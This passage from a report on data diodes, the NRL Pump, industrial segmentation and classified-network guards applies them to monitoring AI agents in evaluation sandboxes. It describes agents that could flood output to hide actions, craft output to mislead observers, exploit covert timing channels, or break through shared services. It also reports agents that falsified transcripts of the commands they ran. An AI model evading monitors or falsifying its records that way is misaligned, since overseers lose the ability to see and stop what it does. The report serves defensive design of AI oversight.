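Because losses cluster, an observer is more likely to lose a continuous passage than scattered words. In minimal's fastest Linux tests with large packets, failed transfers lost between one and six packets. Six full packets hold about 390 kilobytes, or roughly one second of text from all 1,000 agents. Losing all six removes about 100 tokens from each agent's output if the stream mixes the agents evenly, but the whole loss may fall on one agent if its long output is passing through at the time.

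A lost second of text can easily contain a tool call. An observer might then see the result of a command but not the command, or a plan followed by an unexplained change of subject. The display can use sequence numbers to mark the gap. Without that mark, a person or monitoring model can't distinguish missing text from an agent that did nothing.

A receiver that has stopped working can also be mistaken for an evaluation that is sending no data. After a failed transfer, Lidi's receiving program did not exit, and Story and den Besten had to terminate it after 60 seconds. UDPcast's receiver once hung for hours, apparently because it had missed the packet announcing the transfer. *Welcome to Lidi’s documentation!*, the manual for a modified version of Lidi, lists recovery from network interruptions and packet loss among that version's improvements. A live stream needs this recovery more than a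 file transfer does, because nobody can simply restart the evaluation.

Error correction can also delay a live stream if the sender waits to fill a block before sending it. Filling a block the size of Lidi's would take under two seconds with 1,000 agents writing, but about half an hour with only one. Pydiode avoids this wait by adding filler to keep its output at a constant rate. But it checks the complete transfer against a checksum only at the end, so a run lasting several days would also need an earlier check.

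An agent might cause data loss on purpose. If it learned that a flood of output overwhelms the receiver, it could print one just before doing something it wanted to hide. Rate control outside the agent's reach would delay most of the data that would otherwise be lost. Investigators could later fill the gaps from a complete log on the evaluation side, provided that agents could not alter it, but that would be too late for someone deciding whether to stop the run.

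### The Pump

The US Naval Research Laboratory developed the Pump, a device that allows acknowledgements back across the boundary under tight control. Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz introduced it in 1993 to copy data reliably from a less classified database to a more classified one. *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) explains that without acknowledgements, the sender does not know whether a message arrived and may delete its copy before the receiver has one.

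Even an acknowledgement with no content can leak information through its timing. Suppose a program on the classified side can delay each acknowledgement by either 1 or 2 milliseconds. A sequence lasting *t* milliseconds ends with either a 1-millisecond or a 2-millisecond delay, so the number of possible sequences is

*N*(*t*) = *N*(*t* − 1) + *N*(*t* − 2).

The number follows the Fibonacci rule, growing by a factor of about 1.618 every millisecond. The covert channel's capacity is therefore log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits a millisecond. At nearly 700 bits a second, it could leak an encryption key in under a second. Sending every acknowledgement after the same fixed delay would close the channel, but the delay would have to be at least as long as the slowest acknowledgement needs.

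The NRL Pump stands between the two networks and stores each message in a buffer. It acknowledges the message to the sender after a random delay, and separately delivers it to the receiver. The average delay follows a moving average of how quickly the receiver has recently accepted messages. If the receiver slows down, the sender gradually slows down too, so the buffer does not overflow, but the receiver does not control the timing of any single acknowledgement. Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997), in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, note that only programs that can work with such simple acknowledgements can use the Pump, because nothing else comes back.

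One of the two early prototypes relied on TCP's acknowledgements. TCP can acknowledge data before the receiving application has saved it, so the prototype might delete a message that the application then lost. The other prototype waited for confirmation from software next to the application. The laboratory finished a hardware version in January 2004, and *The Pump*, by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, reported about 60 in use.

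The Pump reduces the covert channel but doesn't eliminate it. In *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues at the University of Arizona built their own versions of several such systems. A plain store-and-forward gateway, which passes on messages and acknowledgements without disguising their timing, leaked about 33 bits a second. The Pump leaked less and was 10% to 12% slower, but they could not calculate a useful limit on its leakage because the moving average carries information about the receiver. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues later derived an upper bound in *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (2010), but only for specific situations.

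Ogurtsov and colleagues proposed a variant, the Quantized Pump, with a preset limit on how fast its receiving half can send information back to its sending half. Once per fixed period, the receiving half sends a single bit, which means either "speed up" or "slow down" by a fixed amount. With a period of ten seconds, this return channel can carry at most 0.1 bits a second, as long as the two halves do not influence each other in some other way, such as by sharing a processor.

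If an agent sandbox sent its data out through the Pump, acknowledgements would come back from the observers' network, creating a covert channel into the sandbox. Someone who controlled the receiving machine could use the timing of these acknowledgements to signal to an agent able to measure it. At 33 bits a second, the channel would carry about 89,000 tokens a day, at 4 bytes each. At 0.1 bits a second, it would carry about 270 tokens a day, still enough for a short set of instructions.

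For text, that risk seems hard to justify, because the stream is so small that an operator could send everything several times over a purely one-way link and keep a full log inside. Acknowledgements would be more useful if operators wanted an evaluation to stop whenever its observers lost the stream. Ogurtsov and colleagues describe a similar earlier proposal, in which a device between the two sides shuts down all communication if an acknowledgement doesn't arrive in time. A person then has to reset the device. A sandbox built this way would not run unobserved for long, but its isolation would again depend partly on a device that passes signals inward.

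## One-way gateways in nuclear plants and other industrial sites

US nuclear plants probably have the longest public record of using one-way links to send out monitoring data. Engineers and equipment makers want live data from a plant, but a connection that lets them request it could also let an attacker in. Plants can instead send the data through a unidirectional gateway, which gives people outside the plant a copy to work from.

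### The rules for US reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, issued its first orders on computer security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Since 2009, a regulation has required plants to protect the digital systems that support safety, security and emergency preparedness. Plants can choose how to meet this requirement. They can follow the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 or a template from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, such as NEI's *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010) or its later revision.

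The NRC issued the current version of the guide, Revision 1, in February 2023 with the notice *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023). The draft it put out for comment a year earlier, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), describes an acceptable design with five nested security levels. Level 4, the innermost, holds the digital equipment for safety and security functions, plus any supporting equipment that could disrupt those functions if an attacker took it over. Data may flow only outward between the inner levels, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, and the NRC prefers that hardware enforce this direction. The one-way rule does not cover the outer boundaries, where a firewall may be enough.

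Under the draft, plants should also block lower-level equipment from initiating messages to critical equipment at a higher level, unless a risk analysis justifies an exception. Such an exception could not work over a true one-way link, so the rule seems to matter only where a plant has some other connection.

The NRC warns that a diode alone does not meet its requirement for several layers of defence. An attacker could get around the diode through a supplier, a portable drive, a wireless connection or physical access to the equipment. Software updates also have to reach the equipment by another route, and the plant has to check them for known malware and protect them from tampering on the way.

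Plants are therefore supposed to know about every connection. The draft describes staff physically tracing each cable into and out of a critical device to its far end and looking for undocumented links. They can electronically test connections that they cannot trace physically. A similar check of an agent sandbox should have revealed the open internet access in the tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic and Meta.

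The guide may soon change. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed revising many of the agency's security rules in response to an executive order to reduce regulatory burdens. The accompanying drafts listed in *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) include Revision 2 of the guide. The NRC expects the new version to drop about 19% of the security controls so that plants can prioritize safety and security over general good practice. Applicants for new reactors could also choose a different cybersecurity rule, which is meant to suit a wider range of reactor designs and bases protection on the possible consequences of an attack. The NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) explains how to meet that rule.

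The proposal had probably not taken effect by late October. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a separate licensing rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under that order.

### What inspections show

The NRC checked in three phases how plants carried out their security plans. According to the inspection manual, the NRC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), inspectors first confirmed that plants had separated their more secure network levels from the less secure ones, introduced controls on portable media and protected their most important systems. They then returned to check whether plants had corrected the problems found. In the third phase, which began in 2017, they inspected the complete programmes. According to the NRC, every operating plant had fully implemented its plan by June 2026.

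This does not prove that every plant has a diode at each of the two inner boundaries. Regulatory guides are not binding, and a plant's operator can propose and justify another method. The inspection manual mentions "one-way deterministic data devices" only as an example, alongside firewalls, of boundary equipment that inspectors might select. Much of the detail is also secret because the NRC withholds the substance of its early security orders. Still, one-way links are clearly common in the industry. Story and den Besten write that most of them are used in nuclear plants and in government networks for classified information.

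Two regional inspectors and a specialist now spend a week at each site once every three years. They examine three critical systems, which takes about 70 hours of inspection work, or about 45 if the plant runs its own realistic tests of its defences. The inspectors check that the plant has maintained its network design and the protection at its boundaries, but the manual's instructions are to keep to the minimum sample. A clean inspection therefore gives some assurance about the programme as a whole and much less about any particular link.

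In 2015, the NRC introduced a rule that requires plants to notify it of certain cyberattacks, including some that could have affected safety, security or emergency functions but did not. More than ten years later, no plant had made a notification under that rule. Plants had instead been reporting incidents through the general procedures for safety and security events, so the lack of notifications is neither a count of attacks nor strong evidence that the defences work. The NRC now proposes to remove the separate notifications and rely on the general procedures.

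Even a reliable count of zero would not show how much the gateways contributed, because plants also screen their staff, restrict portable devices and keep many systems apart. In NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, the industry attributes its protection against attacks like Stuxnet, a worm that spread on portable media, to its rules for handling thumb drives, disks and laptops.

### What crosses the gateway

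The links carry measurement records, system logs, performance data, alarms, events and views of operators' screens, according to *Data Diodes*, a set of slides for the electricity industry by Jensen, Coleman and Romansky.

The measurement records come from a database called a historian, which stores each reading with its time. An engineer might use it to compare a pump's vibration this week with last month's. Every such lookup is a request that expects an answer, so it cannot cross a one-way link. Replication solves this by giving the engineer a copy of the database:

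1. Software on the plant side reads new records from the historian over an ordinary two-way connection that stays inside the plant.
2. It sends the records across the one-way link.
3. Software on the other side writes them into a second database.
4. Engineers send their requests to the second database and get their answers from it.

An evaluator could copy the log of an agent's run out of the sandbox in the same way. Researchers could then search the copy as often as they liked without sending anything back in. This would also hide their searches from the agent, which might otherwise learn what they suspected by seeing which records they opened.

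The copy contains only the data that someone decided in advance to send, so an engineer who needs any other reading has to ask someone at the plant to add it. Records lost on the link also leave gaps. An engineer may be able to estimate one missing temperature from the readings before and after it, but a researcher usually can't reconstruct an agent's missing command this way.

Most of what a plant exports has a rough equivalent in an agent evaluation:

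| Data from a plant | Use outside the plant | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the historian | Compare readings over time | Copy of the run's log, with reasoning text, tool calls and outputs |
| Alarms and events | Notice that something needs attention | Warnings from a model that monitors the run |
| System logs | Look for faults or intrusions | Logs from the sandbox and its host machine |
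| Operator's screen | Follow what the operator sees | Live view of the agent's terminal or browser |

Plant alarms and warnings about agents are less alike than the table suggests. A plant alarm often means that a measured quantity, such as pressure, has passed a limit an engineer set. A warning about an agent may depend on how another model interprets a long text that the agent wrote, possibly to mislead that model.

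The people or systems that receive the data can be far from the plant. Jensen and colleagues include cloud services among the possible destinations, and describe a remote centre that receives surveillance and alarm data to protect a site's physical security. An AI model in the cloud could check the copied measurements for early signs of a fault without any connection into the plant. The NRC has listed cloud computing and AI among the subjects its cybersecurity staff are preparing for.

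### Watching without control

When a gateway carries an operator's screen, a specialist elsewhere can see what the operator sees but cannot click on anything. If a turbine's manufacturer notices an unusual vibration, its specialist can telephone the control room and recommend reducing the load, and the operator decides whether to do it. A design for plant systems from the research organisation EPRI similarly separates the systems that operate a plant from those used for maintenance, monitoring and diagnosis. Data passes from the operating side to the monitoring side by one-way methods.

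Chan and Zhou describe the same arrangement for power grids. A utility can combine readings from its control network with data from smart meters and electric vehicle charging stations, which helps it plan and find faults. If the analysis suggests an action on the control network, people pass that suggestion back. Chan and Zhou don't consider this ideal, because some uses of the data need a faster or more automatic response.

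A remote researcher watching an agent would be in much the same position as the turbine specialist. The researcher could see the agent scanning a network it should not reach, call the evaluation's staff, and ask them to pause the run. For monitoring an agent, the plant is a closer precedent than a classified network, where one-way links mostly carry data inward.

The arrangement works only if someone on site can act in time. A plant has control room operators and automatic safety systems, so it does not depend on the remote specialist in an emergency. OpenAI's evaluation had no equivalent on 19 July, when responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs. A researcher watching live would still have had to contact someone with the authority to stop the runs.

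People and control systems can also fail to act on accurate information. Chan and Zhou mention experiments in which attackers' false commands could open a circuit breaker. In a few cases, the breaker correctly reported that it had opened, but the master station did nothing because it had not ordered the breaker to open. OpenAI's staff likewise let the run continue on 27 June after correctly identifying part of what the agents were doing.

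### Use outside nuclear power

Few public figures exist for other industries. Jensen and colleagues report more than 100 installations of products from one vendor, Owl, in North America's bulk electric system, which consists of the larger power plants and the high-voltage grid. The count comes from Owl and excludes competitors' products. It can't be converted to an adoption rate without knowing how many sites could have used a gateway. Story and den Besten cite a 2024 survey report, from a control-system security association and the consultancy KPMG, that found fewer organisations used diodes than other security technologies. The report suggested that a "reputation for complexity and cost" might be the reason. Vendors also describe customers in other industries, but their marketing is weak evidence of how common the technology is.

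Cost is only part of the explanation, because many industrial sites also need data to travel both ways. A grid operator, for example, has to send commands to open and close breakers in distant substations, which an outward-only link cannot carry. Chan and Zhou consider diodes too restrictive for some newer uses of grid data. They note proposals to add a reverse channel but doubt that the result would keep a diode's advantages over a firewall.

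Regulation gives some operators a further reason to buy one-way gateways. According to Jensen and colleagues, a diode can keep equipment out of the category of "critical cyber assets" under the grid's security standards, which presumably spares the operator some compliance work. The nuclear guide is voluntary, and the draft of its current version allows justified exceptions, so Jensen and colleagues overstate it when they say it prohibits outside connections into a plant. But a plant that chooses a different method has to persuade the NRC that it works, so the guide still makes gateways attractive. Operators in unregulated industries have to justify the purchase on security grounds alone.

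The security case for a one-way gateway is stronger where equipment is old. Chan and Zhou point out that many grid control systems will take decades to replace, and that the small processors in their field devices cannot run modern cryptography. A gateway protects these systems without any change to the devices. According to InfraShield, a security company, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre states in its guidance on industrial networks that the boundary becomes the main defence against outside threats because operators find many of these systems difficult to patch or replace. InfraShield recommends data diodes for new small reactors, though a strong boundary does not have to be one-way.

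AI developers can patch and rebuild their sandboxes far more easily than a utility can replace its substations. The argument from old equipment is therefore weaker for them, but it still applies. Agents found another way through Artifactory shortly after OpenAI had repaired and rebuilt it. An evaluator testing agents that can discover new flaws may also have to assume that its software is always vulnerable, even when fully patched.

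### A turbine does not misuse its measurements

In a plant, the gateway defends the sending side from attackers on the receiving side. In its draft guide, the NRC asks for boundary devices that can deal with an attack from a lower security level.

An agent under test would be on the sending side of the gateway. Unlike plant equipment, it might choose its output to persuade the people who read it, write a log entry designed to take over the computer that opens it, or hide information in text that looks ordinary. A gateway working perfectly would still deliver all of this. Plants have little experience of defending against such output, because their equipment has no goals that its measurements could serve.

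If no attacker had ever entered a plant through a one-way gateway, an evaluator could reasonably conclude that outsiders could not send an agent instructions over a similar link, and that the agent would receive no replies through it. But the record would be weak evidence that the gateway could contain an agent, because an agent can do harm with outgoing data alone. Even if turbine readings had never contained stolen secrets, an evaluator could infer almost nothing from that about what an agent could put in its reasoning text.

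Plant readings are also easier to check than an agent's text. EPRI's one-way methods include analog interfaces, in which an electrical signal might represent a single temperature. Engineers know what range to expect, and can often compare the reading with a second sensor or with a related quantity such as pressure. Researchers want an agent's text because they cannot predict it, and they cannot check the agent's stated reasons against a physical law.

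Industrial equipment can send false data once an attacker controls it, so it is not always a trustworthy source. Chan and Zhou cite Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, which infected industrial controllers and damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. It showed that a compromised device could conceal malicious activity from the station supervising it. A one-way gateway would carry false readings outward like any others, and they can cause harm directly by setting off an alarm that leads operators to take disruptive action.

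For grids that need two-way traffic, Chan and Zhou propose a separate, better-protected device that monitors commands on the local network. The master station sends this device an authenticated copy of each genuine command over another channel. If the device detects a command without a matching copy, it treats the command as false and tries to neutralise its effects. The method does not depend on a compromised machine reporting its own behaviour.

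The same principle applies to an agent's monitoring stream. Some of OpenAI's agents made transcripts show a different command from the one that ran, and a one-way link would have passed on the false version unchanged. Observers could detect the mismatch if they also received a record made outside the agent's reach, but they could not use that record to determine whether the agent's reasoning text was sincere.

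## Layered network segmentation in industrial sites

A one-way gateway protects only the boundary it sits on. Elsewhere on an industrial site, firewalls between network layers are typically the main protection, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency. Attackers have crossed such layers several times, often through a misconfigured or overlooked connection.

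### Levels, zones and conduits

One common way to arrange the layers is the Purdue model, which dates from 1990 and ranks a site's systems by how close they are to the physical process. IoT Worlds gives a typical version:

| Level | Typical contents |
|---|---|
| 5 | The internet, business partners and cloud services |
| 4 | The office network |
| 3.5 | A buffer network between office and plant |
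| 3 | Site operations, such as the historian, backups and software updates |
| 2 | Operators' screens and the servers behind them |
| 1 | Controllers that run the equipment |
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves |

The numbering is the reverse of the NRC's levels for nuclear plants, where the highest number marks the most protected equipment. Versions of the model also differ in where they put operators' screens. *Revisiting the Relevance of the Industrial DMZ (iDMZ)*, a post by the security company Tripwire, notes that some diagrams put them at Level 3, although the 1990 original put the operator's console at Level 1.

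NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels. An office computer at Level 4 then cannot contact a controller at Level 1 directly, so an intruder on that computer has to take over machines at the levels in between to reach the controller.

ISA/IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial security, uses zones and conduits instead of fixed levels. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. Two controllers at the same Purdue level can belong to different zones, for example because one runs the emergency shutdown system. Zones can also be very small. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in January 2026 with the US agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from five other countries, gives the example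 of a sensor that can communicate with its own controller and nothing else in its zone.

The buffer network, usually called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, keeps the office and plant networks from connecting directly. In NIST's example designs, all traffic between them must go through services in the buffer. If a manufacturer's engineer needs to reach a machine in the plant, NCSC recommends that the engineer connect to a gateway in the buffer, which relays the session. Because the buffer is exposed to outside networks, NIST warns that an attacker could use a poorly monitored service there to reach the plant network.

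### From a controller to a remote viewer

Suppose that someone switches a controller from "run" to "stop" and the controller logs the change. On a site that follows the advice from NIST and NCSC, the record might reach an engineer at another company as follows:

1. **Level 1 to Level 2.** The controller sends the record to a supervisory server. A network switch between them checks the addresses, port and protocol against a list of permitted traffic. NCSC considers this kind of check the minimum between zones.
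2. **Level 2 to Level 3.** An industrial firewall checks whether the server may send data to the historian. If the firewall can also read the contents, it can let through commands that read data and block those that change something.
3. **Level 3 to the buffer.** The historian copies the record to a second historian in the buffer network. A firewall could control this step, but NCSC recommends a one-way transfer.
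4. **The buffer to the viewer.** The engineer signs in to a remote-access service in the buffer with a password and a second proof of identity. The outer firewall checks the connection, and the second historian checks the engineer's permissions before it returns the record.

Some of these devices can check the form of the record, but none checks whether the controller really stopped. NCSC recommends comparing data with a description of the expected structure and values, including anything encoded inside a field. A plant's log record may have only a few fields with a narrow range of valid values, but an agent's reasoning text could contain almost anything and still pass the same kind of check.

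A firewall has to decrypt encrypted traffic to check its contents, so an attacker who takes over the firewall can read that traffic too.

### Why a firewall is not a one-way link

A firewall that appears to allow only outgoing traffic usually lets replies in. It tracks each connection that a machine inside the network opens and admits the replies without a separate rule. This is convenient for ordinary software, but it also lets an attacker inside the network open a two-way session.

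Industrial guidance mostly assumes that the attacker starts outside. NCSC advises that every connection should begin inside the plant, so that outsiders have no open port to attack. In an agent sandbox, that rule would not address the main danger, because the agent is already inside. OpenAI's sandboxes opened their own connections to the shared package service and received the replies, as the rule allows. NIST observes that sites differ considerably in how they control outgoing traffic and suggests making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones, which an evaluator has even more reason to do than an industrial site.

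Firewall rules also lack a diode's protection against misconfiguration. NCSC describes a simple form of one-way traffic that uses UDP and network rules without special hardware. A configuration change could reopen the return path, even though the setup might look the same as a data diode in normal operation.

A diode's physical limit is also useful in an emergency. NCSC suggests that a site under attack may be able to cut its other connections while a diode keeps sending measurements and logs out. By the same reasoning, evaluation staff could disconnect everything else while observers kept watching the agent. If the monitoring data went through a firewall instead, staff might have to cut that connection too, or trust that the firewall still worked.

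Firewalls remain popular because a plant can permit one type of command from one machine and change the rule later. This flexibility is safe only if someone keeps checking that the rules still match what the site needs.

### Three attacks on layered networks

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to more than 225,000 customers of Ukrainian electricity companies. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, explains that they opened circuit breakers remotely using legitimate credentials. They used either remote-administration tools already in place or control software over a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for remote users. The remote-access boundary failed because it admitted anyone with the right credentials, and ICS-CERT did not know how the attackers had obtained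 theirs. An outward-only link would have blocked both the attackers' commands and the companies' own.

The Triton attack of 2017 crossed at least two boundaries at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attackers were trying to reprogram safety controllers, which shut down the plant when conditions become dangerous. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) cites Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate. He said the plant had a secure architecture "on paper", but the firewall for its buffer network was poorly configured, and the attackers had compromised the VPN at the edge of the organisation's network. They took over the buffer network and moved from there into the control network.

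The second failure was inside the plant. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), a report from the research organisation MITRE, concludes that the plant had not properly separated its safety network and that poor security practices let the attackers reprogram the controllers. The controllers detected a fault in the altered code and shut the process down safely. If they had not, according to Gutmanis, the plant could in the worst case have released toxic hydrogen sulphide.

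The plant could have discovered the attack earlier. A safety controller had gone offline in June, two months before the shutdown that exposed the attackers, but neither the plant nor the manufacturer recognised the cause. Antivirus software had also flagged a password-stealing tool. An outside specialist told Dark Reading that nobody had clearly decided whether the office team or the plant team should check that the security controls worked. The plant's network diagram would not have shown that problem.

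In the most recent of the three cases, on 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, found in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that many of the farms had segmented their networks. But at each farm, the device that served as the firewall also accepted remote logins from the internet without a second proof of identity. An attacker with administrator rights on that device could reach every segment, either directly or by changing its settings. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators lost contact with them.

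Several segments behind a single device therefore provide only one layer of defence against someone who controls that device. After its own incident, OpenAI adopted two independent sets of network limits, which should help avoid this weakness.

### The overlooked connection

The same day, an attacker stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a Polish heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 people. Operators restored the plant quickly, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. The investigation took more than three months. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) concludes that the attacker reached the plant from one of the wind farms, over a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with both sites.

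The grid operator required data to and from the wind farm's controller to travel over a serial link, a simple connection that makes it harder to attack the operator through the farm. The farm met the requirement. But the mobile router also had a management interface that the farm's main firewall could reach, and the operator had set no requirements for it. After taking over the firewall, the attacker logged in to the router and used it to enter the private network.

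The private network's settings allowed any device to contact any other. The attacker found a controller belonging to the heat and power plant that still had its factory password. That controller was also connected to the plant's control network, so the attacker used it to enter that network.

The attacker then tried to log in to the plant's own firewall from the inside and failed, but had already bypassed it through the plant's connection to the mobile network. Replacing the firewall with a one-way gateway would therefore not have helped. The plant should have treated the mobile network connection as untrusted. CERT Polska now recommends that organisations trust a private mobile network no more than the internet if they cannot check its security.

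The plant also had time to notice the attacker, who entered its network by 18 December and scanned it on the 21st, eight days before the shutdown. NIST points out that industrial traffic is more predictable than office traffic, which makes unusual activity easier to detect. A controller that starts scanning its neighbours should stand out. Yet the plant at first blamed the shutdown on maintenance contractors and began recovery work while the attacker was still in the network.

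CERT Polska surveyed several organisations that use private mobile networks and found that the same weakness, settings that let any device contact any other, was common in Poland. It believes such settings are widespread in other countries too, but its report gives no percentages. Every affected wind and solar farm accepted internet logins without a second proof of identity, but the attackers may have chosen those farms for that reason, so they don't show how common the flaw is across all farms.

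An evaluation facility could also have an overlooked connection, like the open internet access in Irregular's tests. An evaluator could install a one-way link for the monitoring stream but leave another route open, such as a router's management port or a supplier's maintenance connection.

### Zones in an AI data centre

Public guidance on segmentation for AI facilities is less developed. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the same US standards agency, divides a data centre into four zones. The computing zone trains and runs models, and the storage zone holds data. The access zone connects the centre to outside networks and checks who is connecting. Administrators run the centre from the management zone, which also handles logging and security monitoring.

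These zones come from supercomputer design and are defined by function, whereas the Purdue model ranks systems from least to most protected. The access zone is the closest equivalent to an industrial buffer network. It contains a gateway that routes requests for AI services to the right servers. Guo and Tomlinson call this gateway a "critical security chokepoint" that operators should closely monitor. They add that it may instead be in the computing zone, for example when it serves AI agents.

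The draft covers only part of what an evaluation facility would need. It describes sandboxes as isolated places for testing and running code, and warns that an attacker may break out of one into the host machine. It also classes autonomous agents as potential insiders. But it does not assign sandboxes to a zone or explain how researchers elsewhere could watch a test. It suggests that operators of a high-security centre can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. Such a limit does not make the connection one-way.

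One of the draft's warnings, which resembles the Polish case, concerns the small management processor in servers that lets administrators monitor and restart them remotely. This processor has its own network connection to the management zone and works independently of the server's operating system. An attacker who takes it over may be able to move from it to the server. An evaluator who checked only the sandbox's ordinary network connections would miss the processor's connection.

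The draft's public comment period ended on 25 September 2026. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that the final version may be included in government contracts, as earlier documents from the agency have been. The draft leaves power and cooling to a separate project, although industrial guidance applies most directly to that part of a data centre.

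### Limiting spread behind a one-way link

A one-way link at the edge of a facility does not restrict contact between the machines inside. Segmentation can. On an undivided network, 1,000 sandboxes form

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

pairs that could communicate. Dividing them into 100 isolated groups of ten reduces this to 4,500 pairs, and isolating every sandbox reduces it to none. CERT Polska recommends the last of these options, called client isolation, for devices on a private mobile network.

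A shared service can reconnect the sandboxes, as OpenAI's package service did, even if the network logs correctly show no direct contact between them. An evaluator therefore has to count shared services as connections, and either give each group its own copy or prevent agents from writing to a common one.

The walls between sandboxes are usually software, so a capable agent may get through, but they can still slow it down and give staff more chances to notice. Defences inside the boundary helped at a third Polish site attacked on 29 December, a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. According to CERT Polska, the intruders had gained accounts that let them move freely between the organisation's systems. When they sent out a data-wiping program, security software on the individual machines detected and blocked it.

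Segmentation can also protect the record of a test. NCSC suggests using data diodes to bring logs and captured network traffic into an isolated monitoring environment, because such data is hard to inspect. If an evaluation stored its logs in a separate zone behind a diode, an agent that took over the sandbox's host machine could send false entries from then on. It could not use that link to read or delete anything already stored there, though it might harm the software that processes new entries.

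## Guarded transfer between classified networks

Military and intelligence agencies use guards to check information leaving a secret network, because a single sentence in an otherwise harmless message can give away a secret. A data diode delivers whatever the sender puts on it, and a firewall usually checks little beyond addresses, ports and types of command, so the agencies need a closer check than either provides. A guard is the main part of a cross-domain solution, a system that connects networks with different security policies.

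Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, describes the main types of cross domain solutions that the US Defense Department uses. A transfer system moves data between networks and filters it on the way. An access system lets someone on a more classified network use a less classified one. Keystrokes and mouse movements go to the less classified network, and only a picture of the screen comes back. Access systems are more common, and researchers could watch an agent's screen through one. But sending keystrokes would open a path into the sandbox, so a transfer system that only sends data out suits live monitoring better.

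### A message leaving a secret network

Suppose a ship's computer on a secret network sends a position report to an ally's less classified network. The report has fields for the ship's number, the time, the latitude and longitude, and the remaining fuel, plus a space for remarks. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from which US agencies choose their security measures, covers such transfers in control AC-4 and its optional additions, called enhancements. A guard that followed them would handle the report roughly like this:

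1. The guard ends the incoming network connection and takes out the report. It does not forward the original packets, so an attack built into their structure goes no further.
2. It works out what type of data it has from the contents, not just the filename, and splits the report into its header, fields and attachments. If a part is encrypted and the guard cannot decrypt it, the guard blocks the transfer.
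3. It compares each part with a format that lists everything allowed. The latitude has to be a number between −90 and 90, for example, and the ship's number can contain only digits.
4. It checks the security label and searches for words or values that must not leave, which it may remove or mask. It then writes a new report from the values it has read, instead of copying the old one.
5. It sends anything the rules cannot decide to a human reviewer. In this report, that probably means the remarks.
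6. It logs what each filter did and releases the report. If the report fails a check or a filter crashes, nothing crosses.

NIST considers the rewriting in step 4 one of the most effective ways to stop attacks and many kinds of data theft. The new version omits anything the guard did not parse, such as extra data after the end of a file.

NIST recommends arranging the filters in a single line, because parallel routes can let a message skip a check. It also recommends at least two independent filters for each type of data, built on different code, so that one programming error does not defeat them all. The program that carries data between filters should do as little as possible, since simple software is easier to verify.

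AC-4 leaves many choices open, including which filters to use and when to require human review, so an organisation can follow it and still have a weak guard. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for AI developers as a set of changes to the same catalogue, so developers who adopt the draft will encounter these controls anyway.

British guidance has moved away from relying on the guard alone. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) asks designers to consider the whole path that data takes, and rejects the idea that one appliance between two networks can eliminate risk. It assumes attackers can find or buy previously unknown flaws and combine several of them, and OpenAI's agents showed much of that ability in July.

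The new guidance has six principles, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *Cyber security* (2026). They replace 13 earlier principles, each of which described a protection against one type of attack, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that NCSC is also retiring its old design patterns for importing and exporting data, but will keep using the 13 principles to assess products for now. As of May 2026, NCSC had yet to publish the replacement patterns. Anyone designing a monitoring system this year may therefore have to follow the new principles while using products that laboratories tested against the old ones.

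### Formatted data and other data

New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), publishes its rules for exporting data in *Data Import and Export* (2025). The rules separate "highly formatted" text, such as the position report without its remarks, from everything else.

On networks classified Confidential or higher, an agency exporting formatted text must check the text's security labels, pass it through a purpose-built filter, check the type and range of each value, and audit the logs at least monthly. GCSB considers such text less likely to hide other data, but says this only partly reduces the risk.

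Other text can contain hidden data. It can also combine facts that are harmless separately but reveal a secret together, which a filter that checks one field at a time would miss. GCSB expects extra automated checks to reduce the risk "somewhat". When software cannot determine how secret the text is, a trusted person should decide.

On the same networks, a trusted person must approve any transfer to a less classified system. Agencies must keep the list of trusted people short and base it on a risk assessment. If the data will cross a network that untrusted people or systems can reach, a trusted person must also digitally sign the data so that the recipient can detect changes.

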